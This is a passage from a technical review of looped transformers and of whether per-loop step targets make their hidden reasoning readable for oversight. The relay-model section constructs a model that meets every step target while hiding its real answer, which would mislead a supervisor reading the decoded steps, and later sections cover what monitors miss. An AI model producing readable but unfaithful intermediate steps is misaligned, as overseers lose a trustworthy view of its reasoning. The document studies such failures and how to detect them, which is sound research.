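Fan and colleagues also tried grading the blocks during the loops. In one version, an auxiliary decoder reads block 1 after loop 1, block 2 after loop 2, and so on. The decoder is a second copy of the language model, used only in training. This version assigns one written step to each loop, so it is a step-target loss in the full sense. They compared grading during the loops with grading after them, using both this decoder and the model's own output head.

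| Reader | Graded during the loops | Graded after the last loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output head | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| Auxiliary decoder | 69.9% | 68.4% |

Without any step loss, accuracy was 63.3 percent, so the written steps help under every schedule. Assigning them to particular loops makes little difference. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with one reader and raised it by 1.5 with the other, and repeated runs of either default version varied by about 0.9 points. For this kind of problem, accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer or avoid step targets for each loop. The auxiliary decoder was less reliable in smaller models. With GPT-2, it reached 35.5 percent, compared with 44.1 for the output head.

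The number of loops mattered far more. Separate models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6, 52.6 and 70.0 percent. When Fan and colleagues stopped the six-loop model after two loops, it still scored 40.0 percent. Much of the two-loop model's failure must therefore come from training rather than from having too few loops for the computation. Giving each block only one position for the text lowered accuracy to 49.7 percent, while five positions were enough for 67.5 percent.

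### Reading the solution back

After the last loop, the output head's first choice matched the token in the reference solution 70.9 percent of the time on GSM8K test questions, compared with 9.4 percent in a model trained without the step loss. Removing the step loss lowered answer accuracy by only about seven points, so the model can evidently solve most of these problems without storing the steps in a form that its output head can decode.

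The decoded steps sometimes follow a different route from the reference. One question asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. The reference counts the sprints, 3 × 3 = 9, and then computes 9 × 60 = 540. The first two blocks of LOTUS instead decoded to 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, which is equally valid.

To test this more widely, Fan and colleagues took 341 training questions for which they had a second correct solution that was not in the training data. For each number that appeared in only one of the two solutions, they recorded the highest probability the output head gave it at any of the 150 positions. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 93 percent for numbers in the trained solution, 1.4 percent for numbers in the alternative and 0.03 percent for random numbers from other questions. About 64 percent of the alternative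 numbers were among the top five tokens in at least one position.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the states hold unseen but valid reasoning. The random numbers are a weak control for this claim. A number such as 24 may score well because it is the product of two numbers in the question, whether or not it belongs to a valid solution. Wrong results calculated from the same question would be a better control.

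The readings are also hard to use without the reference. Most problems need fewer than six steps, and the loss ignores the unused positions, so the model never learns to leave them blank. On a question about selling eggs, the first three blocks decoded to a correct solution ending in 9 × 2 = 18, but the fourth decoded to the false equation 18 × 2 = 18, so a supervisor would have to work out where the reasoning ended. On another question, the last block decoded to a jumble that included both the correct total, 160, and the model's answer, 180. Fan and colleagues describe the readings as diagnostic and note that a noisy one can accompany a correct answer. They did not swap blocks between questions to test whether the answer depends on the decoded steps.

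Hidden vectors can also be readable when a method generates them one at a time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a complete reference solution from the vectors of Coconut and CODI for 65 to 93 percent of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. On two logic datasets, however, they found that the models hardly needed these vectors.

### Rewarding every loop without prescribing steps

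Another way to train the intermediate loops is to reward them when the final answer is right, without saying what each loop should contain. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, did this with Ouro. In standard reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely. For a token y, the quantity to increase is

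A · ln p(T)(y)

where p(T) is the prediction after the last loop and A is positive if the solution did better than the others for that problem and negative if it did worse. Their method, RLTT, replaces this with

A · Σₜ wₜ ln p(t)(y)

so the reward applies directly to the prediction after every loop. Although Williams and Tureci describe this as rewarding the path of the model's hidden reasoning, every loop has the same target, namely the token that the model went on to write. When A is positive, the formula is a same-answer loss multiplied by the reward.

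The method worked well for accuracy. The table shows the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro's percentage scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with different numbers of loops.

| Reward applied to | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop only | 32.4 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| Every loop | 37.4 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

Part of the gain comes from shorter solutions, which are more likely to finish within the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Williams and Tureci doubled the limit, the gap at four loops shrank from 14.4 to 9 points. The model still gets most of its accuracy from the first two loops, as one would expect if each loop is trained to predict the same token.

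Williams and Tureci checked whether this pressure had made the early states too similar to the final one. On 30 problems, similarity to the final state rose steadily from 0.85 after loop 1 to 0.98 after loop 3, which they take as a sign that later loops still do useful work. The similarity scores don't show what that work is.

They also describe LSRL, an earlier method for Huginn that does judge the content of each state. It decodes the states into text and has another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, score that text, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by about four points. The scorer can accept any sensible step, so no one has to write a reference solution. But the reward depends on how the scorer rates the decoded text, and earlier attempts to read steps from Huginn's states give little reason to trust that this text records what the loops computed.

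### Passing a decoded word to the next loop

Liang and colleagues' swaps showed that the next loop may be unable to use a result that is easy to decode. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. They trained a two-loop model on individual facts, such as "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol", and on questions that combine two facts, such as who the wife of Alice's son is. The loss covered only the final answer. The model learned all the individual facts about one group of people but was trained on no combined questions about them.

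On new questions about this group, the output head gave Bob, the intermediate answer, a probability of almost 100 percent after loop 1, but the model answered only 8.3 percent of the questions correctly. The layers had learned to look up facts from input words, and the hidden vector that encoded Bob was quite unlike the input vector for the word "Bob".

Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the model. Between the two loops, they mixed the hidden vector h with the input vector of the word decoded from it:

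h_new = (1 − α) · h + α · (input vector of the most likely word)

Accuracy rose to 25.9 percent with α at 0.1 and approached 100 percent with α at about 0.5. Loop 1 had found the right person, and loop 2 could look up the next fact once it received the name in a familiar form. A step target for loop 1 would not have helped, because the decoded name already matched that target almost perfectly.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model. After each loop except the last, it averages the input vectors of all words, weighted by the probabilities the output head gives them, and adds the result to the state. With this change, the model scored almost perfectly on both groups of people. On ordinary language, a 440-million-parameter DiscoLoop model averaged 50.5 percent across seven benchmarks, and the same model without the change averaged 49.3 percent.

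This design is attractive for oversight because the next loop receives the same prediction that a supervisor can read. But the continuous state also passes through unchanged, so the next loop may still use information that the decoded word leaves out.

The benefit also seems to depend heavily on details of the model and training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used similar facts in a simple sentence format, and DiscoLoop correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of the questions about the second group. Fu and colleagues had reported about 95 percent on much the same kind of sentences. Zhang and Chen suggest that DiscoLoop also feeds its first guess at the final answer back into the state, so loop 2 can copy this guess instead of looking up the second fact.

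Zhang and Chen's experiments also show that the next word in a text can be the wrong target for the state that has to produce it. Language models normally learn to predict every next word. In the sentence "Alice's son's wife is Carol", the word after "Alice's son's" is "wife", but the intermediate result the model needs there is Bob, the name of Alice's son. Zhang and Chen built a looped model that decodes a word at that position and passes it to the second loop. When they trained it to predict every word, it answered none of the questions about the second group. When they removed the single target "wife" from the loss, accuracy peaked at 81 to 98 percent, depending on the run, but later fell below 15 percent.

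### What a written solution leaves out

Methods that use written steps as targets assume that the steps are correct and complete. The reference solution to one GSM8K test question that Fan and colleagues examined skips a step. In the question, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then two more, then half of the rest, and has five left. The solution computes 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, then gives the answer as 18 without showing how to undo the sale of the first third. A model trained on such a solution would have no target for that step. Solutions written by another model can also be flawed, and Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that checking the final answer can let through many wrong steps.

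As with algorithmic hints, the recurrent block must also be able to compute each step in a single loop, but people divide solutions into lines that are easy to read. In the egg question, the reference subtracts two numbers in one line, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. LOTUS spread the same work over two blocks, 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9. If each loop had its own target, loop 1 would have to do both operations to match the reference.

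At the other extreme, one written token could stand for many loops. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which each token summarises a fixed number of consecutive steps and the steps in between stay in the state. Ordinary next-token training gives the model no targets for those hidden steps, so it may not learn them. The paper suggests grading only selected states, which would avoid writing out every step but leave the computation between graded states unchecked.

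A reference solution is usually one of several valid solutions. The arithmetic problems that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used had a median of five. A model that writes out its reasoning can stay with one solution, because it can read back "3 × 60 =" and continue with 180. LOTUS, however, scores each position separately. If half of the training solutions to similar questions began with 3 × 3 = 9 and half with 3 × 60 = 180, the step loss would be lowest when each position split its probability evenly between its two possible tokens. The most likely tokens could then combine into 3 × 60 = 9. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss discourages such mixtures, because the model must reach a correct answer from all the blocks together.

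With one target per loop, the loss would penalise the other route, just as single-hop targets penalise repeated squaring. If the targets came from the reference solution to the James problem, the loss would penalise a model that computed 180 metres per day in loop 1 instead of 9.

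## What a per-iteration loss leaves uncontrolled

Step targets don't determine what each loop computes, even when they are complete and the model meets all of them. The next loop also receives the parts of the iteration state that the reader ignores, and these parts can drift or hold information that later loops use. Sharma and Vu demonstrated drift in one property of the state, its length.

### Why the loss ignores length

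The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Before the output head, most language models normalise the hidden vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. This normalisation, r, satisfies r(αh) = r(h) for every positive number α, so the states h and 2h give the same prediction and the same loss, even though 2h has twice the norm.

It follows that the loss has no gradient along the length of the state. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss changes as α moves away from 1 is g · h. The loss doesn't change with α at all, so

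g · h = 0

The gradient of an iteration's own loss is at right angles to the state, so the loss can change the state's direction but gives no signal to lengthen or shorten it.

For example, a reader might divide the two-number state (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, and use the results, 0.85 and 1.13, as scores for Max and Eve. Max then gets 43 percent and Eve 57 percent. The state (300, 400) gives the same percentages. If the target is Max, the gradient of the loss at (3, 4) points along (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the state because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first number and lowers the second. This turns the state towards Max without changing its length, to a first approximation.

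The state's length still affects the next loop. In many transformers, each layer normalises its input, computes an update from the result and adds that update to the unnormalised state. Because (3, 4) and (300, 400) are identical after normalisation, they get the same update, say (2, 0). The short state becomes (5, 4), which now favours Max, while the long one becomes (302, 400), which still favours Eve. Sharma and Vu show that, in general, an update turns a state by an amount inversely proportional to the state's length. The direction of a very long state is therefore hard for later loops to change.

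The result is exact only for idealised normalisation. Real models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the difference is negligible. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of the published 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro by factors from 0.1 to 10, its loss barely changed. In Lam-Muir's small model, rescaling a state changed the scores by at most 0.00007 and never changed their order.

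### Lengths in the tens of thousands

Sharma and Vu trained language models with 44 and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each model ran its whole stack of layers four times, with no normalisation between loops. They applied the loss to either the last loop or every loop, and used either a normalised reader or a raw one, which skips the normalisation. The table gives the average length of the final state for each model, including two variants that they added as controls.

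| Loops graded | Reader | 44 million | 129 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Normalised | 5,674 | 5,997 |
| Last only | Raw | 15 | 24 |
| Every loop | Normalised | 39,207 | 56,051 |
| Every loop | Raw | 44 | 77 |
| Every loop | Raw, but normalised after the last loop | 57 | 83 |
| Every loop | Normalised, plus a penalty on length | 17 | 22 |

Applying a loss to every loop didn't control the length of the states. With normalised readers, they ended up several times longer than when only the last loop had a loss. The exact figures mean little, because they varied by about half between runs and a few tokens dominate them. In one of the smaller models, the median length was about 3,000, but the states of one token in a hundred were longer than 340,000. Still, the gap between normalised and raw readers is far too large to be due to chance.

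A raw reader changes more than the visibility of length, so its results alone can't prove the explanation. The penalty is a better test because it keeps the normalised reader and adds only a small loss term for long states. It limited length just as well. Another remedy is to normalise the state between loops, as Ouro does, so that its length isn't passed to the next loop. Reweighting the loops' losses and shrinking the state by a learned factor after every loop both left lengths in the thousands.

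The long states made extra loops almost useless. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. In the smaller models with a loss at every loop, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four when the readers were normalised. With raw readers, it fell from 5.14 to 4.94.

Sharma and Vu also checked whether the growth carried useful information. After every later loop, they reset each token's vector to the length it had after loop 1. The loss rose by no more than 0.0055 in any model, so the growth was drift and did not store hidden results. However, the reset only cut the vectors to about half their former length, because they were already long after loop 1.

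The models graded at every loop were trained to produce the same answer at each one. The proof doesn't depend on the target, so it also applies to step targets, though the amount of drift may differ. A model with step targets has to change its output from Max to Eve to Kai, which a very large hidden vector would make difficult, so the losses at later loops should indirectly discourage extreme growth. They can do so only for the loops used in training. In the five-box experiments described earlier, models with step targets generalized much further beyond their trained length when the researchers also held the size of the hidden vectors constant.

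### A relay model that meets every target

Sharma and Vu tested only the state's length and left its other properties to future work. The following is an argument about what a step-target loss permits, not a finding about trained models.

Many directions of a state can have no effect on a reader's output. The ring models of Sesodia and colleagues have hidden vectors of 256 numbers, but their output head computes only 18 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. At least 238 independent directions of the normalised vector therefore have no effect on any score. A model like Qwen has far more tokens than numbers in its hidden vector, so almost any change of direction will alter some score. But some directions can still barely affect the loss, because changes along them affect only tokens with negligible probability.

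Suppose the state at the answer position of a relay model has three parts:

- v, a visible code for one name, which the reader uses
- u, a hidden code for one name, which the reader ignores
- c, a counter that records the number of the loop

Each part is a row of zeros with a single 1, so the state always has the same length and normalisation makes no difference. With f(x) again standing for the person x passes to, the model follows these rules for a relay of three passes that starts with Ben:

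1. In loop 1, set v to f(Ben) and u to f(f(f(Ben))).
2. In loop 2, replace v with f(v) and keep u.
3. In loop 3, copy u into v.
4. In any later loop, replace v with f(v).

| After loop | Hidden part u | Visible part v | Reader's output | Step target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kai | Max | Max | Max |
| 2 | Kai | Eve | Eve | Eve |
| 3 | Kai | Kai | Kai | Kai |

The model meets every target, so if the reader gives the visible name 99.96 percent of the probability, the loss is 0.0004 at every loop, the same as for a model that makes one pass per loop. Yet this model had the final answer after loop 1, and loop 3 doesn't use Eve. A supervisor who reads Max, Eve and Kai would wrongly conclude that the model got its answer by following the relay one pass at a time.

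The model also passes Shapiro's checks. Its decoded states match their steps, and if it runs for a fourth and fifth loop, it outputs Ana and Leo. Shapiro concludes from such results that stepwise computation is how the converted Qwen works, "not a performance for the grader". The results rule out simple answer lookup, but the converted Qwen could still work the way this model does.

Training may not favor such a model, because the model has to make three lookups in loop 1, while the stepwise model reuses a single lookup and gets a direct training signal for it. The hidden route also fails when a relay has more passes than the block can make in one loop, so reliable answers far beyond the trained length are evidence against it. The risk is greater when a model can already guess the answer in one pass, as with the converted Qwen model, which seemed to keep its one-pass method despite the step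 targets.

Once a hidden route exists, gradients from the loss after loop 3 can also preserve it, because loop 3 copies u into the visible part.

### Results at positions without a grade

The model could store Kai at another token position instead of in a hidden direction, because the loss usually applies to only one position. In a relay prompt of 100 tokens, a step-target loss on Shapiro's model would apply to one vector of 896 numbers per loop and leave the vectors at the other 99 positions unsupervised.

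If the starting name comes before the word "three" in the prompt, the relay model could store Kai at "three" and use attention to bring Kai to the answer position in loop 3. The vector at the answer position could then hold only Max after loop 1 and only Eve after loop 2, so even a reader that recovered everything in that vector would miss the shortcut.

Supervising more positions doesn't help if the loss applies to them at different loops. In the version of LOTUS that supervises one block per loop, Fan and colleagues leave 125 of the 150 extra positions without a step target at each loop. The sixth block could already hold the last step after loop 1, but the loss wouldn't apply to that block until loop 6.

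### Three tests that separate the two models

Swapping the whole vector between relays that share a table can't show whether the answer came from a lookup or from a stored name. More selective tests can distinguish the stepwise model from the one with a hidden answer.

| Test | Stepwise model | Model with a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the visible name from Eve to Ida after loop 2 | Answers Tom (Ida passes to him) | Still answers Kai |
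| Train a new reader to find the final answer after loop 1 | Near chance | Finds Kai |
| Erase the hidden part after loop 2 | Still answers Kai | Has no answer to copy |

The first test changes the step variable and nothing else. In a real model, researchers have to find the directions in the state that carry this variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the state so that a fixed number of the new coordinates carry it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that DAS requires a runnable version of the intended procedure and pairs of prompts for which the correct answer after the swap is known. Both are easy to produce for a relay.

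The search can also find the wrong directions. If both relays share a table and the donor starts with Ana, swapping the hidden part alone turns Kai into Tom, which looks like success. The researcher should therefore use a donor with a different table and check that the swap changes the reader's output from Eve to Ida. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because later loops can rebuild what the researcher replaced, as Wang and Reid found in Ouro. A relay model might work out Kai again from the prompt without having stored him anywhere, but it would still fail the test of step correspondence because its later loops don't depend on the decoded step.

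The second test uses a reader that wasn't involved in training, such as a linear probe fitted to the final answer. It should cover every token position, not just the graded one. Probes often detect names from earlier steps, so finding a name that the relay has not yet reached is more informative. Finding Kai early doesn't prove that loop 3 uses that name, and a probe can miss the name even when it is present.

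For the third test, suppose the reader computes its scores as A · h. A researcher can remove everything these scores don't depend on by replacing the state with

h_new = A⁺A h

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If A reads only the first of two numbers, for example, this turns (5, 7) into (5, 0). The other token positions need a similar treatment, such as resetting them to their values before loop 1. A model that still answers correctly after this has very little room for a hidden route. Failure is harder to interpret, because the erasure also removes the loop counter and anything else that an honest stepwise model may need. A fairer version would keep the counter and erase the rest.

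### What researchers have tested so far

No study seems to have patched only the step variable in a looped transformer trained with step targets, or erased the directions its reader does not use. Shapiro mentions "counterfactual splice measurements" of the state but reports no results from them.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* reports the closest causal test, on models whose original training graded only the final answer. In one run, the model is at node C, whose link leads to D. In the other, it is at A, whose link leads to B, while C's link leads to E. The researchers copied the attention pattern of selected heads from the first run into the second, which redirects attention to C's link but leaves the contents of the second run in place. The small graph models then answered E in 77.8 percent of cases, and Ouro did in 71.1 percent. Neither run would normally give that answer, so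 the final loop must have read the next node from the link that attention selected. This is good evidence of a real lookup, although the models also contained the added linear layers that control how far they advance. The researchers did not repeat the test on their step-target models.

Fan and colleagues tried another way of reading the states of a step-supervised model, the version of LOTUS with an auxiliary decoder. After the last loop, they applied the decoder's output head to the states without its other layers. The top token matched the reference solution 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent when the full decoder wrote out each step from the state it had graded. The two readings use states from different loops, so they aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that much of the computation that produces the steps happens in the decoder. Fan and colleagues were looking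 for the graded steps, not for later results that the loss had missed.

Researchers have run cruder tests on models that generate hidden vectors one after another instead of looping. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) added noise to these vectors. Almost all the methods still answered some questions correctly under strong noise, which the researchers take as a sign of shortcuts. On ProsQA, a set of logic questions, only CoLaR, the method with stronger supervision, got much worse. This suggests that supervising the steps can make the answer depend more on the hidden vectors. It doesn't show which information in them matters, because noise damages the decoded step and any hidden answer together. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has the same limitation, because it set one whole vector to zero at a time. Adding noise to the vector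 at the answer position after loop 2, or setting it to zero, would disrupt both relay models.

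## Matching the number of loops to the number of steps

A looped model can make every step correctly and still give the wrong answer if it stops after the wrong loop. In a three-pass relay that ends with Kai, a model that makes one pass per loop answers Kai if it stops after loop 3. It answers Eve if it stops too early, after loop 2, and if it stops too late, it answers Ana after loop 4 or Leo after loop 5. Many looped models instead learn to settle on an answer, and would give Kai after loops 3, 4 and 5.

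Stopping the settling model late doesn't change its answer, but the extra loops compute no further steps. By loop 5, the advancing model has computed who holds the token after five passes, a result the settling model never computes.

On some tasks, a looped model's state should not settle. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, used one loop per step to simulate Rule 30, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. On this task, they write, "a model whose state settles has failed". They trained models on 1 to 12 steps, grading only the final row. After 60 steps, a plain looped model, which adds each loop's update to the whole old state, got none of the 64-cell rows completely right. Multiplying the old state by 0.9 before adding the update raised accuracy at 60 steps to 99.6 percent. Small errors then faded while the row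 kept changing, so a model can be stable without settling.

### A count from outside

The simplest solution is to tell the model how many loops to run, as Shapiro did in every test of the converted Qwen model. This is easy when the question states the number of passes, since a short program could find it in the text. But for most questions, nobody knows the number in advance.

The right number of loops also depends on how many steps the model takes per loop. A model that advances two nodes per loop needs four loops for an eight-step walk. If it ran for eight loops, it would overshoot unless it settled on an answer. Le and colleagues recommend that researchers report reasoning steps and loops separately, for both training and testing.

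### How an exit gate decides

A learned exit gate estimates after each loop the probability λₜ of stopping there, provided the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

qₜ = λₜ · (1 − λ₁) · … · (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 after the first three loops, the stopping probabilities are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.65. Their running total first passes one half at loop 3, so a model with that threshold stops there.

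Ouro uses a version of this design, which comes from PonderNet, a 2021 method. These probabilities also weight Ouro's losses during pretraining. Zhu and colleagues explain that this weighting can reinforce itself. Later loops usually have lower losses, so the gate gives them more weight, they receive more training, and their losses fall further. The entropy term in Ouro's loss counters this effect.

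In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. If I is the amount by which loop t reduced the loss, the gate's target for the probability of continuing is

σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A loop that helped a lot is a reason to continue, and one that hardly helped is a reason to stop.

That is sensible for a model that settles, but it would give the wrong targets for an advancing relay model. Suppose the reader gives Kai a probability of 10 percent after loops 1 and 2, 90 percent after loop 3, and 10 percent again after loop 4. Loop 2 brings no improvement, so the target for continuing is 0.44, which slightly favours stopping too soon. Loop 3 reduces the loss by 2.2, so the target is almost exactly 1, and the gate learns to continue past the only loop that has the answer.

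Ouro's gate also stops late. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six loops, the gate stopped them 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the output token had become final. Ouro usually keeps the same token, so the delay mostly wastes computation. In an advancing relay model, a delay of three loops would change the answer from Kai to Ida. With the published code, even an earlier stop would not save computation, because the code runs all the loops and then picks one loop's output for each token, as Pagadala (2026) points out in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*

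### Right on 70 of 768 questions

Shapiro tried to train a stopping component for the converted Qwen model. The test had 768 questions, 64 at each length from 1 to 12 steps. When Shapiro supplied the right number of loops, the model answered 759 correctly, or 98.8 percent. A stopping component trained on the correct counts chose the right loop for only 70 questions. One trained with a PonderNet objective and no correct counts always chose loop 12, which was right for 64 questions, as any single fixed choice would be. A third, for the adapter version, also chose the same loop for every question, though not loop 12.

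Shapiro's explanation is that the component, which worked from an average over the state, probably never received the information it needed. During training, the loop count was set from outside using the number of steps, so the block needed only the current symbol and the table to make its next step and didn't need to keep the total in its state. The PonderNet objective couldn't compensate, because when only one loop's output matches the final answer, finding the loop with the lowest loss is the same problem that the component had already failed to solve when trained on correct counts.

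This is plausible but untested. Probing the same average for the total number of steps would show whether that information was missing or the component failed to use it. If it was missing, adding the number of passes left to the step targets might supply it.

### Difficulty is not progress

Gates do better at recognising hard questions. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) trained six-loop models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, grading every loop against the final answer. The learned gates stopped later on longer expressions, but the models trained with them performed worse than models trained with fixed loss weights, which gave 30 percent of the weight to loop 1, 21 percent to loop 2, and so on.

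The fixed-weight models had no gate and stopped once the leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. They reached 98 percent accuracy with 1.5 loops on average. Gated models trained towards the same pattern of weights needed at least 2.8 loops to reach 95 percent, and none reached 98 percent.

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze models of both kinds and trained new gates on their states. The new gates worked well on the fixed-weight model but did not improve the one trained with a gate. The original gate had therefore harmed the model during training by changing how strongly each loop was graded, which produced poor states regardless of the rule used to choose among them.

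None of this shows that a gate follows individual steps. A model that solves expressions with up to ten operations in 1.5 loops on average can't be doing one operation per loop. The gate stops later when the model takes longer to become accurate. This could help save computation, but a supervisor can't use it to determine which operation the model has reached.

### Stopping when two loops agree

A model can also stop without a gate, when another loop hardly changes its prediction. Geiping and colleagues used such a rule for Huginn, and Kohli and colleagues later tested it on their models of memorised facts. It often stopped too early, because the prediction sometimes hardly changed between two loops while it was still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues' improved rule also required the prediction to have low entropy.

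Pagadala compared two ways of deciding when to stop Ouro's loops, one based on agreement between loops and the other on a trained probe that predicts whether the answer will change again. Over three sets of multiple-choice questions, the probe was not shown to save more loops. On a fourth set, which was not used to develop the probe, it stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Compared with Ouro's own gate, the probe saved more loops when Pagadala chose the thresholds under a strict limit on lost accuracy, but fewer under a looser limit.

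Both methods need a model whose output stops changing. The advancing relay model outputs Max, Eve, Kai and Ana in turn, so no two successive loops agree and the agreement rule never stops it. Its confidence doesn't show when to stop either, because it can be as high for Kai after loop 3 as for Ana after loop 4.

### Random stopping points in training

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) made models less sensitive to the stopping point by varying it during training. The models learned tasks such as binary addition and copying on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and were tested on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols. One training schedule always ran 20 loops, and another ran one loop per symbol. A third added or subtracted up to five loops at random. In the last, RL-Halting, the model learned its own distribution of stopping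 points. Each example stopped at a loop drawn from this distribution, and a low loss at that loop made the model more likely to stop there in future.

Kuo and colleagues measured the percentage of longer inputs for which at least one loop in the tested range gave the correct answer, and the percentage for which the loop chosen by the method's own rule did.

| Loops in training | Addition, any loop | Addition, chosen loop | Copying, any loop | Copying, chosen loop |
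|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 62.3 | 33.0 |
| One per symbol | 22.1 | 14.3 | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| One per symbol, ±5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

With a fixed schedule, the model often produced the right answer at one loop but stopped at another. Random stopping nearly eliminated this problem. RL-Halting did best on addition and two other tasks, but on copying it reliably chose among loops whose answers were mostly wrong. Its copying results varied little between runs, so consistent results did not indicate a good method.

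Kuo and colleagues suggest that random stopping helps because it trains neighbouring loops to support the same answer. That is a drawback when each loop should match one step. If the model stopped at random after loop 2, 3 or 4 on a three-pass relay, the target would be Kai each time. The model would have to reach Kai by loop 2 and keep that answer through loop 4, so the loss would train it to settle on an answer instead of making one pass per loop. Randomising the loop count is compatible with step targets only if the target changes with the count, to Eve for two loops and Ana for four.

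### Latent overthinking

Many settling models get worse if they run for too many loops, even though settling is supposed to make extra loops safe. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew for some loops and then shrank steadily, though more slowly in models trained with varying loop counts. Ouro models also became less accurate when Olszowiec and colleagues ran them for six loops instead of four. The smaller base model's accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt fell from 60.5 to 58.0 percent.

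Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this latent overthinking and attribute it to later updates that overwrite correct results. They tested TRM, the small puzzle network described earlier, on very hard Sudokus. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872. Of the puzzles it had solved early on, 19.7 percent were wrong again 36 updates later.

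Their remedy, InfiLoop, doesn't let a new state simply replace the old one. If z(t) is the block's new output, the state becomes

h(t) = h(t−1) + γₜ · (z(t) − h(t−1))

where γₜ lies between 0 and 1. The model computes γₜ by comparing a learned score for the new output with the accumulated scores of earlier ones, which fade with age. A low score leaves the state mostly unchanged. On average, γₜ was about 0.40 while the model was still searching, jumped to 0.91 at the update that solved the puzzle, and then returned to 0.56. No loss had trained the score to recognise correct grids, so this jump might serve as a stopping signal, although Li and colleagues didn't use it as one.

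In the comparison with TRM, InfiLoop reached 90.9 percent accuracy at 1,872 layer applications and lost none of the puzzles it had solved. Its best reported score on these Sudokus is 97.9 percent. In the test of very long runs, most of the benefit came early, with accuracy rising only from 92.4 percent at 3,744 layer applications to 92.7 percent at 24,960. TRM's decline over long runs also depends on training. A second TRM, which Li and colleagues trained with the original recipe, still reached 83.7 percent at 24,960 layer applications.

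It is unclear how far the remedy extends to language models. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that InfiLoop requires training from scratch and is largely untested on models with billions of weights. The paper's own method gives the model a signal for how many loops have passed and uses it to adjust the size of each update. At loop counts not used in training, the GSM8K score fell 0.8 percent from its best with this method and 77.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

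Protecting old results also suits Sudoku better than the relay. A correctly filled Sudoku cell stays correct, so overwriting it is always a mistake. In the relay, Max is correct after loop 1 but wrong after loop 2, so the model has to overwrite him. Overshooting to Ana therefore differs from overthinking, because the model has made a correct but unrequested pass and its state is undamaged.

### What a monitor has to know

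A monitor can't mark a decoded name right or wrong without knowing which step the loop was supposed to hold. Suppose it decodes Ana after loop 4 of a three-pass relay that ends with Kai. Ana is correct if the model was meant to continue to the next pass, but wrong if it was meant to hold its answer. Kai would be one pass behind in the first case and correct in the second.

A monitor could instead check each loop against the one before. Eve followed by Kai matches a line in the table, whatever the loop number. This check still depends on knowing how many passes the model makes per loop, because a model that makes two would go correctly from Eve to Ana and fail. The monitor also has to check every loop, starting from Ben, because a model can make an error and then continue correctly from the wrong state. When Kavuncu and Hafez damaged the state of their Rule 30 model with the 0.9 factor badly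 enough to change some cells, about half of the runs went back to applying the rule correctly, but to the wrong row. In the relay, a slip from Eve to Ida in loop 2 would lead to Tom and then Zoe, and a monitor that checked only the later loops would find only valid passes.

A model can make each step correctly and still answer with the wrong person if it stops at the wrong loop. Shapiro's model made almost every step correctly when it had the right loop count, but its stopping component would have chosen the wrong loop for about nine questions in ten. A monitor therefore needs a record of where the model stopped and an independent count of the steps the question required. If the model stops separately for each token, as Ouro's published code allows, the monitor needs a record of the stopping point for every token.

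## Whether step targets are worth using for oversight

Looped models reached the market in 2026, so companies now have to decide how to oversee them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after the technology publication The Information cited an anonymous source who said the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes how quickly the report alarmed safety researchers, who use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in a form that people can't read. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

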